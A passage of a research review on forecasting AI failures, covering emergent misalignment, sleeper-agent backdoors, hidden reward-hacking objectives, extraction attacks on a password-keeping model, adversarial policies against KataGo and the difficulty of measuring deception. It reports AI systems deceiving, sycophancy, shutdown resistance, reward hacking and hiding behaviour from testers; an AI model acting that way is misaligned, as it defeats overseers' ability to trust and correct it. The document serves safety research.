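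The evidence for a threshold is much weaker than the evidence that the trend was not visible in small models. Four models in the sample have 200 billion parameters or more, and two of them are versions of the same DeepSeek model, so something peculiar to one or two developers' methods could explain the pattern. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge this. When they trained twelve models on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation rose to 0.90, but all twelve, including the smallest, became misaligned. The size at which the problem appears therefore depends on the training data.

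In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on thirteen flawed datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, each on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.57, Llama-3.3-70B 0.31, Gemma-3-4B 0.22 and Gemma-4-31B 0.08, with no clear relation to size. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, and Ministral also lost general ability, which may have inflated its score. Within this range, who made the model and how seems to matter more than its size. The experiment can't test what happens above 200 billion parameters.

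Excess training could also explain part of the apparent effect of size. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and found that most had nearly mastered the insecure-code task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet significantly misaligned. All models trained for the same number of steps, so those that learned quickly kept training long after they had learned the task. Stopping each model at the same level of skill would separate the two effects.

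Stopping training early prevented emergent misalignment in five of the seven runs that had shown it, while preserving at least 90% of the models' skill at the task. On the main test, it never achieved both with the medical data, because those models became misaligned at about the same time as they learned the task.

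## Forecasting a model's failures before it is trained or released

Early stopping helps only after a developer has trained a model and tested its saved copies. Researchers have tried several ways of predicting particular failures sooner or with less work. Some read the training data and predict how a model trained on it will behave. Others test a finished model on a few hundred queries and predict its worst response to many thousands. Still others deliberately train a flaw into one model, hoping it will behave like a similar flaw in another.

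### Predicting failures from the training data

Developers often adapt a model by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate a set of example answers. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether the side effects can be predicted by reading the examples. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets of 1,000 examples each and measured 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and resistance to shutdown. Ten datasets have a subtle flaw in one subject, such as business advice that flatters the user or coding help that is deliberately half-hearted. Six contain ordinary factual answers, and sixteen draw on real training conversations, most of them with flawed examples mixed in. They did not train every model on every dataset, but the combinations gave over 5,000 forecasting questions about how likely a given dataset is to make a given failure more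 common in a given model.

To find the true answers, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, each with one bad option, and had every model answer them 20 times before and after fine-tuning. A failure counts as having emerged if the model picks the bad option more often after fine-tuning, and the increase is both statistically significant and larger than the increase after training on harmless data. The second condition matters because, with so many questions, even a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant.

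For the final test they held out nine datasets and the five most capable models: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Nemotron-3 Super, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. All 426 test questions pair an unfamiliar model with an unfamiliar dataset, and the failure emerged in 95 of them. The forecasting system uses four numbers that are available before the training run:

- α: how often this failure emerged in the weaker models after training on other datasets.
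- γ: how consistently the new dataset pushes a model towards this failure. One AI searches the data and writes a short report, and another reads the report and gives the score.
- B: the highest such score that the dataset receives for any of the failures.
- b: how often the target model already picks the bad option.

A logistic regression, fitted to the weaker models' results, turns them into a probability:

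P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

Each input is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 48% for a dataset one standard deviation above average on both γ and B, and to 71% if the failure also emerges unusually often (α = 1). γ and B are almost perfectly correlated, so the regression cannot separate their effects, and the negative weight on γ does not mean that flawed data protect a model. Leaving γ out hardly changes the forecasts. B is useful because a dataset that produces one failure tends to produce many.

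The main measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The failure emerged in 95 questions and did not in 331. If each question in the first group is paired with each in the second, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the higher probability to the case where the failure emerged, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The system scored 0.80. Frontier models that only read a sample of the data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and the target models did worse than chance when they forecast their own behaviour.

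Some of the 0.80 comes from knowing which failures are common. Ranking the questions by α alone, without looking at the dataset, gives 0.71, which is higher than any frontier model's score. But for a given failure, α is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer predict which of several datasets will cause sycophancy. Within a single kind of failure, α scores exactly 0.50 and the full system scores 0.79, so reading the data does improve the forecast.

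A high AUROC also does not guarantee that the probabilities are accurate. The Brier score tests this by averaging the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The system scored 0.134, a modest improvement on the 0.173 that a forecaster would get by saying 22% every time.

### Why results from weaker models helped less

The obvious way to predict how a dataset will affect a strong model is to train weaker models on it and see how it affects them. Chen and colleagues gave three frontier forecasters a table of such results, and the forecasters' AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table, and adding more than about seven brought no further improvement.

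One reason may be that models react differently to the same data. Among the weaker models, the choice of dataset accounted for 33% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 19% and the kind of failure for 8%. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, and from noise. A weaker model's result therefore reflects both the hazard of the data and that model's own reaction to it, which a stronger model may not share. The table also listed only weaker models that had trained on the same dataset, so it could be sparse or empty.

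The comparison somewhat favours the four numbers, however, because they went into a formula fitted to thousands of outcomes, while the weaker models' results went to AI forecasters with no training for the task. When GPT-5.6 Sol forecast from the four numbers, its AUROC was 0.785, so reading the data improves AUROC by only a few hundredths over watching weaker models. (Its Brier score was 0.206, worse than forecasting 22% every time.) A formula fitted to both kinds of evidence might predict better than either kind alone.

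A more serious weakness for extrapolation is that the formula hardly depends on the model. α, γ and B are the same whichever model the developer plans to train, and b adds little. The system ranks datasets by hazard and gives nearly the same forecast for a weak model as for a strong one. It could not have anticipated an effect that appears only in very large models, as emergent misalignment from insecure code seems to.

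### What multiple-choice answers leave out

Chen and colleagues also used their forecasts to clean training data, removing 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations that the system flagged. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models they tested were less misaligned than without filtering. They also had an AI auditor hold 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning, the version trained on the cleaned data averaged 2.91 and the one trained on all the data averaged 2.95, a difference well within the noise. Even on the multiple-choice questions, deleting 244 conversations at random worked better for GPT-4.1 than deleting the flagged ones. So a forecast of which option a model will pick is weak evidence about what it will do in a long conversation.

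The restriction to fine-tuning also matters, because in reinforcement learning the model produces the outputs it learns from, so nobody can read them all before training starts. Even with fixed examples, small details can have effects that a reader would not expect. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics answers that ended in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed 10% of its answers. When each training example began with a sentence stating the rule, it boxed 95%. When the added sentence was instead an unrelated remark that the question came from a larger set of problems, it boxed 62.5%, and they have no explanation for this.

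### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Once a model exists, a developer can test it directly, but perhaps on only a thousand queries, while users will send billions. A failure too rare to appear in the test may still happen every day after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk of such failures before they occur.

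Their method relies on the fact that a model's answers vary. A query that the model refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but with 10,000 attempts per request it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Each query has an elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and p is informative even when the test produces no failures.

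Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. They then look only at the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, says that the highest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. If it is the one called the Gumbel distribution, then far enough into the tail the share S of queries that score above ψ satisfies

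ln S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. This is a straight line, so they fit a and b to the ten scores by least squares and extend it. The highest score to expect among n queries is the one that a share 1/n of queries exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

Reversing the first formula turns this back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line puts the one-in-a-hundred query at p = 0.0001% and the one-in-a-thousand query at p = 0.01%. Then a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and the line continues as follows.

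| Number of queries | −ln p | Score ψ | Highest expected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries, n, reduces −ln p by a third, so −ln p follows a power law in n. The developer has seen no query with more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a failure, but should expect some query among a million to cause one about one time in fifteen. By the same extrapolation, roughly one query in 2.4 billion would cause a failure at least half the time.

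The worst query is not the whole risk. The chance that at least one answer is harmful, when each query gets one answer, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 people each send a query with a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined chance by drawing values of p, a single query's chance of failure, from the measured scores and the extended line.

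### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and split them into small tests and large simulated deployments. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. For efficiency, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of about a factor of 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecast.

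In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. Forecasts for the worst query were off by 17 percentage points on average, and 75% of forecasts were right about whether any query would succeed more than half the time. The method also beat the simpler one at forecasting which system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) would make a model choose self-preserving or power-seeking options, but that test again used multiple-choice questions.

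All these tests drew the small sample and the large one from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show what happens when the small sample misses a rare kind of query. In one experiment, a model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are attacks that an algorithm has optimised against it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts and is too low. In all eleven models they tried on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest chance of a reply opening with an offensive word.

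A better formula will not improve the forecast if the scores on common queries carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the model itself so that its highest scores fall on a line. In the password game, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. A version that barely alters the model reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They also point out that a model trained to lower its risk score might do so without becoming safer.

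Estimating p by counting also takes many samples, tens of thousands for a one-in-10,000 event. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from a version of the model they altered to be less safe. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one, so an answer that is a thousand times more likely in the altered version counts as a thousandth of one. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocently rewording a request could change its risk by orders of magnitude, so a test needs many wordings of each request.

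In the method's formula, n is the number of queries, and no term represents capability. The constants a and b describe one model, so a developer who trains a stronger one has to measure both again. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and always for the same model they had sampled.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more representative by using real conversations, which also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI counted them again in real use after release.

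When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold between models, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many rates hardly changed. The largest error was for calculator hacking, a type of reward hacking. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that respond differently. They estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

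Running more queries would not reveal an error like this, because a million replayed conversations with an unrealistic tool would have given the same wrong answer more precisely. Replaying conversations from one model's users can forecast how the next model will behave, but only once the next model exists.

### Model organisms

AI researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" from biologists, who study mice and fruit flies to learn about human disease. In AI, it means a model, often a small one, that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so that they can study it. In the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explains that researchers can use such a model to try out the remedies they would use on a real case. *Three types of model organism* adds that a model organism can prove that a kind of failure is possible but never that it is absent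 elsewhere. If researchers make the flaw as hard to remove as they can, success in removing it is evidence about real flaws only if they have good reason to think that the real ones are easier to remove.

The best-known model organisms are sleeper agents, which are models with a planted backdoor. In 2024 Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* reported that standard safety training failed to remove the backdoor, and that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger better and so hide the behaviour. The backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

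That result has only partly held up. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, where simple training on an unrelated task, talking like a pirate, could remove the backdoor. The original work used Claude models without safety training and possibly a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters. The replicators predict that pirate training would also have worked on the original models, but they could not test this. In Canale's experiments, by contrast, the backdoor usually survived when the defender did not know the trigger. So whether a backdoor survives seems to depend at least as much on how researchers plant it and try to remove it as on the model's size.

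Emergent misalignment has been easier to reproduce, but the same data does not produce it in models of every size. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study's headline rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They also cite earlier work in which training Qwen3-32B on flawed medical data made about 42% of its answers misaligned, while training it on insecure code had no effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts after training on flawed medical, financial or sports data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, even after allowing for size, which could matter for stronger models. They caution that such models may simply be more sensitive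 to fine-tuning of any kind.

A third model organism has the hidden objective of exploiting biases in the reward models that score it. In 2025 Anthropic repeated the three training stages of an earlier study and released the resulting model. The objective carried over to situations outside the training data, and testers who could only converse with the model did not uncover it. This shows that the training method can be repeated, but not that a flaw of this kind would behave the same way in a much larger model.

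### How construction affects the result

A model organism may differ from a naturally flawed model in ways unrelated to the flaw. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that several published organisms produce junk words or recite their training text. When asked to imagine a world, one started describing a fictional AI system from its training documents. An auditing tool that seems to find the flaw in such a model may instead be detecting this damage.

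*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined this for tools that look for hidden behaviour inside a model. Most model organisms acquire their flaw in a separate step at the end of training. When the researchers instead mixed the data that teaches the flaw into the model's original post-training, the tools fairly often found less. How much the tools found varied strongly and unpredictably with several training choices, even among organisms that showed the behaviour equally often.

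Trained behaviours can also be shallow, meaning that further training easily removes them. De la Fuente and Conmy took a version of Qwen3-32B that researchers had trained to adopt a philosophical outlook meant to make it less self-interested, and trained it further on harmless material. This could erase the outlook while leaving the model's abilities intact. The outlook lasted better when the earlier training had included some of the model's own ordinary answers. A remedy that removes a planted flaw may likewise work only because the flaw was shallow.

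### What would justify relying on a forecast for a stronger model

The 426 test questions in *Alignment Forecasting* come from five models and 27 training runs, so they are much better evidence of how well the method predicts results on new questions than on new models. The five held-out models are also far weaker than today's best. Before relying on the method, a developer would want forecasts registered in advance for several models stronger than any used to fit the formula, with outcomes measured in long tasks and after reinforcement learning. Those forecasts would have to be right in cases where a strong model reacts differently from weak ones, and the current formula can barely represent such differences.

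Extreme-value forecasts are closer to practical use, because a developer can apply them to the finished model just before release. They could help with the earlier decision of whether to train a stronger model only if a and b changed in a regular way from one model to the next, and Jones and colleagues did not look for such a pattern. A developer would also need evidence that the test includes every kind of query that matters, which is hard to get if the model may be a sleeper agent. If a sleeper agent's trigger never appears in the test, the scores may all be low and the line may fit them very well. Researchers could measure how often this happens by running the forecast on model organisms whose triggers they know and leaving those triggers out of the sample.

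For model organisms, the evidence would have to show that a remedy gives the same result when researchers install the flaw in different ways and in models of different sizes. Remedies for backdoors currently fail that test. The remedy would then have to work on a flaw that nobody planted, in a model larger than the organisms. Reward hacking that arises in ordinary training is a good candidate, because developers already find it in their largest models and can check whether a fix developed on a small organism removes it there.

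## What narrow systems beyond human level have shown

Nobody can yet test a forecast on a generally superhuman system, but some board-game programs have played better than any human for years. In these games, researchers can look for regularities both below and above human level.

### Predicting strength on larger boards

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same for every board size, but larger boards are much harder to play well. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones tested whether results on small boards predict results on larger ones. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a network learns a game entirely by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible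 continuations, and training shifts the network towards the moves the search favoured.

Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games. The results gave each copy an Elo rating, as in chess. If two players' ratings differ by Δ, the stronger should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

For each board size, Jones took the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. Between random play and perfect play, these best ratings follow

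Elo = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · n − 4,400,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, n is the width of the board and perfect play has a rating of 0. Ten times as much compute adds about 500 points. A player with twice its opponent's compute is about 150 points stronger, so it should win about 70% of games (Jones gives roughly two-thirds). Setting the rating to 0 gives the compute needed for perfect play. Each extra row and column multiplies it by 10^(430/510), or about 7, so a 9 × 9 board takes over 100,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board.

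Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, this is a power law. If a player's strength is defined as γ = 10^(Elo/400), then γ grows roughly as C^1.3, and the player's chance of winning is their γ divided by the sum of both players' γ. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found power laws of this kind in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

When Jones fitted the formula only to small boards, it accurately predicted the curves for larger ones, and the error fell exponentially with each board size added to the fit. Jones also found that training could replace search at a regular rate. On the 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search during play to perform equally well. A tester who gives a program little time to search could therefore badly underestimate what it can do with more time.

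Several features of Hex made the extrapolation work. The game gets harder along a single dimension, the width of the board, while its rules stay the same. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, which gave Jones a fixed reference point at every size. Games took so little compute that each pair of networks could play 1,024 of them, enough to measure a win rate to within about three percentage points. Performance also improved smoothly, without the sudden jumps that Jones had thought possible. Jones chose the formula after trying several on the finished results, so the test was not fully blind. On boards larger than 9 × 9, researchers could still compare programs with one another or check whether a program's judgements are consistent, but they would have no perfect player to measure against.

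### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Elo ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports an exception. In Go, players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's groups. The researchers trained a program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

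The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that blocked this mistake and trained a new adversary with 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is more than KataGo needs to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until just before it lost the ring.

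The adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo would make it about 600 points stronger by the Elo formula, yet it loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

In ordinary play, even the best humans need a head start to beat KataGo. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's leading player, won a three-game series against it with a two-stone advantage. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the advantage at about 17 points and reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The Korean journalist 천 reports in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (2026) that Shin lost the first game heavily but won the last by 11.5 points. In the second game, Shin planned to settle large areas early,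 leaving KataGo less room to catch up. The match suggests a gap of around two stones under these conditions, though three games give only a rough estimate.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary lost all 50 test games against one of the newer networks, but after further training it won 47% of games against the same network. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested KataGo's later networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. The other was a new Go program based on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

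| Defence | Positions examined per move | Best attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| More such training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table does not show a trend, because the attackers trained for different lengths of time and KataGo searched different numbers of positions. The 91% came from a new type of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and it worked less well when KataGo searched more. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. Humans find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to stop one often failed against the next.

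The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks. One adversary won 81% of games against the network from the nine-round training when the network examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the network examined 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find attacks using less compute.

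KataGo's developer had suggested that the flaw came from convolutions, which process the board in small neighbourhoods and might not recognise a large ring as one group. The transformer's defeat makes that unlikely to be the main cause. Self-play is now a leading suspected cause. A program that plays only itself may never build the rings that would expose its misjudgement, so training doesn't correct it. The flaw also barely lowers the program's rating, because such positions rarely arise in the games between strong players that determine it.

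### Whether weaker programs gave a warning

Researchers had already used adversaries to defeat simulated robots that performed below human level, and had found inputs that fool highly accurate image classifiers. These weaker systems gave forecasters a general reason to expect similar blind spots in superhuman programs, and that expectation would have been correct.

There were also good reasons to expect the opposite. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as players of real-world games like Go improve. In theory, idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it to analyse their games, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses.

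Testing an early version of KataGo would not have revealed the attack that beat the final version. An adversary trained against the early version did poorly against later ones. The adversary that beat the final version did poorly against the early one, though it did work against a version from about a quarter of the way through training. The early version's failures would therefore have been a poor guide to the final version's, even though the same developer trained both by the same method.

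A simpler test could have confirmed the flaw once somebody suspected it. The transformer program misjudges ring positions even on an 11 × 11 board, much smaller than the standard 19 × 19. But this tested a strong program on a smaller board, so it doesn't establish that a weak program would have made the same mistake.

Forecasters also lack a formula for how the compute needed for a successful attack grows with the compute used for defence. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring scaling laws for this relationship. Forecasters could use such a law to estimate how much defensive training would make an attack require an impractical amount of compute, without having to predict the attack itself.

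### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Superhuman play is easier to anticipate if people can learn the ideas behind it. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players do not already have.

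They represented each concept as a direction v in the network's internal activations. AlphaZero's search compares a preferred line of play with inferior ones. If z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along an inferior line, they looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a direction might represent a plan that AlphaZero is pursuing. In other cases they reversed the inequality to find something that AlphaZero avoids.

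Most of the directions were not useful for teaching. The researchers tried each concept on a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the example positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because these did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

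Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, they tried new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
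| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it straight away. The advanced pawn leaves the enemy king exposed, which makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile in one continuation. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

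The evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but its counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Random positions from AlphaZero's games helped the AI student much less than lessons on a concept did, but the researchers made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues call the human study a proof of concept.

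The results can also be read as a test of prediction. The grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in difficult positions, though they still missed more than half. This is some evidence against the usual argument from chess that people can foresee a stronger program's victory but not its moves. The grandmasters never received a description of any concept, so the study shows that experts can learn something from examples, but not that they can explain it. A longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a player who chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected it in a later puzzle on the same concept. That concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material, and the researchers suggest that it might need more examples.

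### Proofs that people can trust without understanding

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day of its release, without anyone having to learn its ideas first. Their check gives almost no information about how Claude behaved. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof would be equally valid however much Claude had contributed. It also doesn't record how many false arguments Claude put forward on the way, or whether Claude presented them as correct. Anyone forecasting how honest the next model will be would need that information.

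The proof also came with little warning. Earlier in 2026, after Claude made progress on a related question about prime numbers, Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The magazine was describing the state of the problem, not making a forecast, but its statement illustrates how hard it can be to predict from an advance on one problem when a related one will be solved.

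Another case shows that people can disagree about what they wanted from a proof even when it is correct. In September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 autonomous agents found a solution that "blows up", meaning that some quantity in the flow becomes infinite. OpenAI published a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that nobody therefore has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

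The proof relies on an external force acting on the fluid. According to Scientific American, this solves the official problem as written, but many experts had imagined a version without such a force, and it is unclear whether the method could be extended to it. A proof checker can confirm that a result matches its specification, but not that the specification captures what people meant. If careful experts can leave such a gap in a famous mathematical problem, we should expect larger gaps in a written rule such as "do not mislead the user".

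The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Buckmaster, who had been developing an approach to the problem with Alpöge, asked OpenAI's Bubeck whether the model had access to his private prompts to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. By Buckmaster's account, Bubeck said no but would not answer whether the model's training had involved user data. The Lean file cannot settle this, because it would be identical either way. For the same reason, it cannot settle other questions about conduct, such as whether any of the agents exceeded their permissions while working on the proof.

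### How much depends on fixed rules and a clear score

In mathematics, people don't need to predict whether a model will make things up, because a proof checker rejects any invalid step. Some safety properties of software can also be stated precisely, such as that a program never reads memory outside its own area, and a checked proof could provide the same assurance there. Most questions about an agent's conduct can't yet be stated this precisely, so people still have to rely on regularities in its behaviour.

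Those regularities are harder to find outside games. Jones could make Hex more difficult by adding a row and a column to the board, but nobody knows the equivalent for honesty. Longer tasks are one candidate, but they also bring new tools, more opportunities to deceive and different reasons to do so. If dishonesty increased with task length, researchers would have to work out which of these changes was responsible before they could extrapolate the trend.

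A clear score also made it possible to search for failures in Go. The adversary learned to beat KataGo because each game had an undisputed winner. To search for deception in the same way, researchers would need a grader that recognises successful deception. With a flawed grader, they would miss some real failures and mistake some grading errors for failures.

Tseng and colleagues regard Go as an especially favourable place to achieve robustness, because the programs are far above human level, the attacker has few legal moves, and a program can play well against attackers without playing worse against everyone else. If they are right, their failure to achieve it is a bad sign for messier domains. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If self-play caused the flaw, a language model that learned from many people's writing might not share it. The results still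 show that a system can outperform every human on average and be unreliable against an opponent looking for its mistakes.

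## Measuring behaviour that humans cannot check

Honesty has no clear score like the score of a game, so researchers who want to plot a trend in it need thousands of judgements about whether a model was honest, and judges make mistakes. Random mistakes only scatter the points. But if judges miss more dishonesty as models improve, the slope of the trend changes too, and researchers who have only the judgements cannot tell whether the models' behaviour has really changed.

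### Why a good test result can mislead

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes) gives four reasons why safety is hard to test. He contrasts AI with cars, for which crash tests are a fairly good guide to real crashes. If the tests miss a problem, the worst case is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky thought that testing what an AI can do mostly worked this way too, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

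He names his first reason after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while officials caught many of his rivals doping. Investigators later found that Armstrong had led a sophisticated doping programme. If developers change a model's training and then find fewer cases of deception, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught, since any of these would reduce the number of cases they detect.

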